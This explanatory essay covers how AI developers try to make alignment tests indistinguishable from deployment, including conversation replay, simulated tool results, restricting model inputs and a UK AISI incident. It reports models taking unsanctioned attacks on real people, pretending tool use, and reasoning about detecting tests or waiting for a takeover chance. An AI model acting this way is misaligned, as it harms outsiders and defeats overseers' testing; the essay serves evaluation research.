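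In the chess example from *Entanglement*, a robot that plays on someone's behalf might see the whole room, but a fixed black-and-white camera would be enough, and so would a person typing in the opponent's moves. The current position fits in about 30 bytes. The AI can't recommend a sensible move with much less than that, but a tester can make up a position with almost no effort.

The minimum information an AI needs depends on how good the result has to be. To add up a project's expenses exactly, it needs every exact amount. If there are 20 amounts and an error of $1,000 is acceptable, someone can round them to the nearest $100 before the AI sees them, because each rounding changes the total by at most $50.

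An AI can suggest decent hiking spots for a holiday without knowing the traveller's exact budget, but a single missing invoice makes a tax return wrong. Missing information is therefore more suspicious in some tasks than in others. Nobody expects a holiday request to include every detail, but a person who leaves out half their invoices doesn't seem to want a correct tax return, and a model might conclude that it is in a test.

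However, a task can need a lot of information and still be easy to fake. A tester can derive a freelancer's invoices, receipts and bank statements from one invented ledger. Faking becomes much harder when the information has to match things the tester doesn't control. *Entanglement* describes a conflict between the United States and China in which one side asks an AI for help. The AI would need to know how both countries and the rest of the world were behaving. Nobody has all of that information, so a tester couldn't stage the scene convincingly.

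The effort a realistic test takes also depends on who runs it. An outsider who wants to know whether a model would sabotage the next AI system has to invent the system, the research data and the staff, but the company building that system already has all three.

The conjecture can't hold for every important task. Proving a famous theorem, for example, may need no information about current events, and a tester can set such a problem without faking anything. *Entanglement* focuses more on jobs that could give an AI power, such as developing AI, assisting a government or army when the stakes are high, and helping run very influential companies.

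Minimum entanglement still has no formal definition, partly because it makes sense only for a range of possible tasks. If there is only one task and it is known in advance, a slip of paper with the right answer solves it without needing any information. As a rough substitute, *Entanglement* suggests measuring effort in dollars or working hours. Researchers could compare the effort people put into instructing an AI for real work with the effort testers put into imitating that work, and check whether the ratio predicts how informative the tests are.

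### A cheap test in 2032

A commenter under Kovařík and Gavenčiak's post objected that a model can't estimate the price of a test without knowing when it takes place. A model whose training data ends in 2026 might be running in 2032, when the same scene costs far less to stage. If the price halved every year, a scene that cost $64 million in 2026 would cost $1 million in 2032. Testers might have good reasons to run an old model, for example to compare its forecasts with what happened.

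Kovařík agrees that people should run such tests, but argues that they wouldn't deter a model that is waiting for a chance to take over. Suppose the model sees such a chance in 2028, and nobody then could afford to fake it. The chance is either real or part of a test run in about 2032. If the model always acts on chances like this, it will take over in 2028 and the 2032 test will never happen, so it has no reason to worry about the test.

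This answer assumes, as Kovařík says, that a real chance is likely to arise. It also assumes that the attempt succeeds, because people who defeated it would still be there in 2032 to run tests. It doesn't cover smaller harms, such as sabotaging one research project, because they don't stop anyone from testing copies of the model later. A model considering such a harm can't rule out a later test in the same way. But the possibility of a later test deters the model only if it would lose something it cares about by failing, and the result would come too late to inform the 2026 release decision.

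### Showing the deployed model less

If testers can't fake everything a deployed model sees, the company can let the model see less, as long as the same restrictions apply in tests and in deployment. If the company cut off the internet only during tests, a working connection would show the model that it was deployed.

A company could keep a model off the internet permanently, but Kovařík and Gavenčiak consider this unrealistic for most of the applications where AI would be most valuable. It could have the model refuse some requests in both testing and deployment, which has the drawbacks described earlier for blocked web pages. It could also lower the quality of the real data to match what testers can fake, for example by reducing the resolution of its cameras. Going from 4K video to 640 by 480 discards about 96% of the pixels, which may not matter for counting cars but would for reading a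 label.

A need-to-know rule is more precise. Staff give the model only the facts its task requires, hide names and dates, and review each request for more. Invented data is then easier to pass off as real, because the model is used to seeing little. Following the rule takes time, though, and Kovařík and Gavenčiak expect that staff under pressure would start handing over whatever the model asked for. If staff were stricter in tests than in real use, the model could notice the difference.

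Splitting a job among several models is another way to limit what each one sees. *Entanglement* questions whether this reduces the information involved or only moves it between models. In the fraud example, one model could check invoices and another the payroll, but a third would have to compare their findings, and it would need much of what they had seen.

All these restrictions are limited by the access a task requires. A model can't do someone's taxes without knowing their income, or plan a military operation without secret data. If the company restricts a model further, the model is easy to test but useless for the job. Restriction therefore suits narrow work with few connections to the outside world, which was already the easiest kind to fake.

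Some people propose the opposite approach of putting deliberate mistakes into real use so that mistakes no longer suggest a test. Kovařík and Gavenčiak reject this because a company can copy only the flaws it has thought of. It also can't put errors into information that the task depends on, such as the figures in a tax return, so a model could look for flaws only in that information.

"Faking Only What an AI Model Observes" presents asking the model to cooperate as more promising. The company could explain that realistic tests are expensive and ask the model not to look at more than it needs, and to report when it becomes confident about whether it is in a test. But if a job requires close study of real events, even a model that follows these instructions will be able to tell that the job is real.

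### Replaying real conversations

Testers can also take their material from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays ChatGPT conversations with a model it has not yet released:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, and remove identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and delete everything after it.
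3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model check the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and look for new ones.
5. After the release, check real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The tester doesn't have to invent anything, because everything the new model reads comes from a real user or from the model that answered at the time.

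Williams and colleagues checked whether replayed conversations look like tests by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking it to classify them. They also searched the reasoning in those transcripts for signs that the model suspected an alignment test, and for metagaming, which here means reasoning about how people oversee the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use the term in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*.

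| Kind of episode | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Replayed conversations were almost as hard to recognise as real ones, but the testers' task was easier in this experiment because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. A new model would read an older model's replies and might notice that they are not in its own style.

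Replays also helped Williams and colleagues forecast changes in the rates of forbidden content. Among the kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with only 7 using a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model was about as accurate overall, because many rates hardly moved. The largest error was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the replay system and the real service.

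Replay counters the act-only-when-sure strategy better than a polished artificial test can, because it puts evidence of real use into the tests. If OpenAI replays long, detailed conversations that nobody would pay to invent, that detail no longer proves to a model that it is in real use. A model that acts only when it is 99.99% sure would never act on that evidence if more than one in 10,000 such conversations were replays.

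This protection covers only situations that have already occurred. If a company gives its new model powers that no earlier model had, old conversations won't contain the opportunities those powers create. A replay can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

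Outside testers don't have OpenAI's records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need realistic tests. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with the public WildChat collection. Forecasts based on its conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

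### Replaying work with tools

The replay of a chat ends when the new model replies, but an agent may go on to use hundreds of tools. The recorded tool results fit what the old model did, so they may not fit what the new model does. Rebuilding the outside systems as they were at the time is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

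Williams and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.4, make up the tool results, as in a Petri audit, but gave it far more information. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the codebase from the time of the session, and search a database of earlier tool results. It also had read-only access to network services.

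A judge then saw the beginning of a session with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Each kind of help raised this rate, much as real codebases improved the audits by Kissane and colleagues.

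This is the best published result for tool outputs made up on demand. But the judge was also based on GPT-5.4, which is older than the GPT-5.5 model being tested, and a stronger judge might have found more differences. The researchers used only sessions for which they had the complete code, and they compared one turn of work at a time, not a project lasting weeks.

A company can go further and test a model on a task that its staff really need done, using the real files and messages but adding an opportunity to misbehave. Kovařík and Gavenčiak consider this the most promising approach. Realistic results don't always require a company's own records, though. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built an artificial setting for research tasks and varied the reason for the research, the type of activity, whether the model faced replacement and how much freedom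 it had. None of the models they tested could reliably tell transcripts from this setting apart from real deployment data.

Even a test based on real work needs some staging. Someone who tests a model on a grant proposal they have already submitted must hide the date, the confirmation email, the ticked-off item in a task list and the status page on the funder's website. This takes a few minutes, but for a year-long project with dozens of staff, testers might have to alter thousands of records, any of which might contradict another.

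### A test has to be harmless

Testers don't yet know whether they can trust the model, so they have to stop it from doing serious harm during tests. In deployment, the company has to give it some real power to do useful work. Some researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. It remains even if every file in the test is genuine, because a model that can detect whether its actions could do real damage can detect whether the episode is a test.

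The same problem affects attempts to measure how realistic a test is. Researchers can build one setting that looks like a test and another that looks like deployment, and see whether the model behaves differently. But both settings have to be safe, so a capable model could recognise both as tests and behave well in both, and researchers wouldn't see it misbehave until they had deployed it.

How easily a model can notice the difference between a test and deployment depends on the task. A model that answers one question from a ChatGPT user never learns what the user did with the answer, so replaying the question hides the difference almost completely. But an agent that sends an email may wait for a reply. The testers can't deliver the email, so they have to invent the reply, and the model can judge whether it sounds like the person it wrote to.

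### A test with real consequences

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs from July 2026 in which seven models had to solve a security challenge in a simulated computer network. The institute deliberately gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a skilled human attacker could do. It also had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off.

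In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only vigilant individuals prevented it.

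The test used a real internet connection, but Mythos 5 still called the people it targeted "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. The institute therefore accepted the danger of a real connection, yet the model did not reliably believe the connection was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known more about its situation. They returned to the point just before it submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary that stood in for the agent's earlier text. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a version of Petri with no internet access generated the tool results. The investigation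 used both rewinding and generation on demand.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually told the researchers, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

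Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish its task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 did not behave like the cautious model in Kovařík and Gavenčiak's argument. A model like Mythos 5 can reveal its faults even in a test it takes for a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence.

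They also ran 100 simulated security challenges with eight models to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0 to 1% of runs. But the newer Anthropic models also wrote that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

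GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Another model had made up these results on demand. The same technique gave OpenAI a nearly even score with real codebases and records, but it failed here against one of the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra's attacks still broke the rules of its task, but they are weaker evidence of how it would act on the real internet.

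UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests in July but no longer is. The institute is building monitoring that can block an action as it happens and finer controls over what agents can reach.

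Testers also have to check that the restrictions work. Anthropic's models reached the internet by mistake in four incidents, and the company's first search missed one of them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases as serious.

A possible compromise is to give the tested model read-only access, as OpenAI did with its simulator. If the model can read real pages but not change them, the tester has to fake only the effects of the model's own actions.
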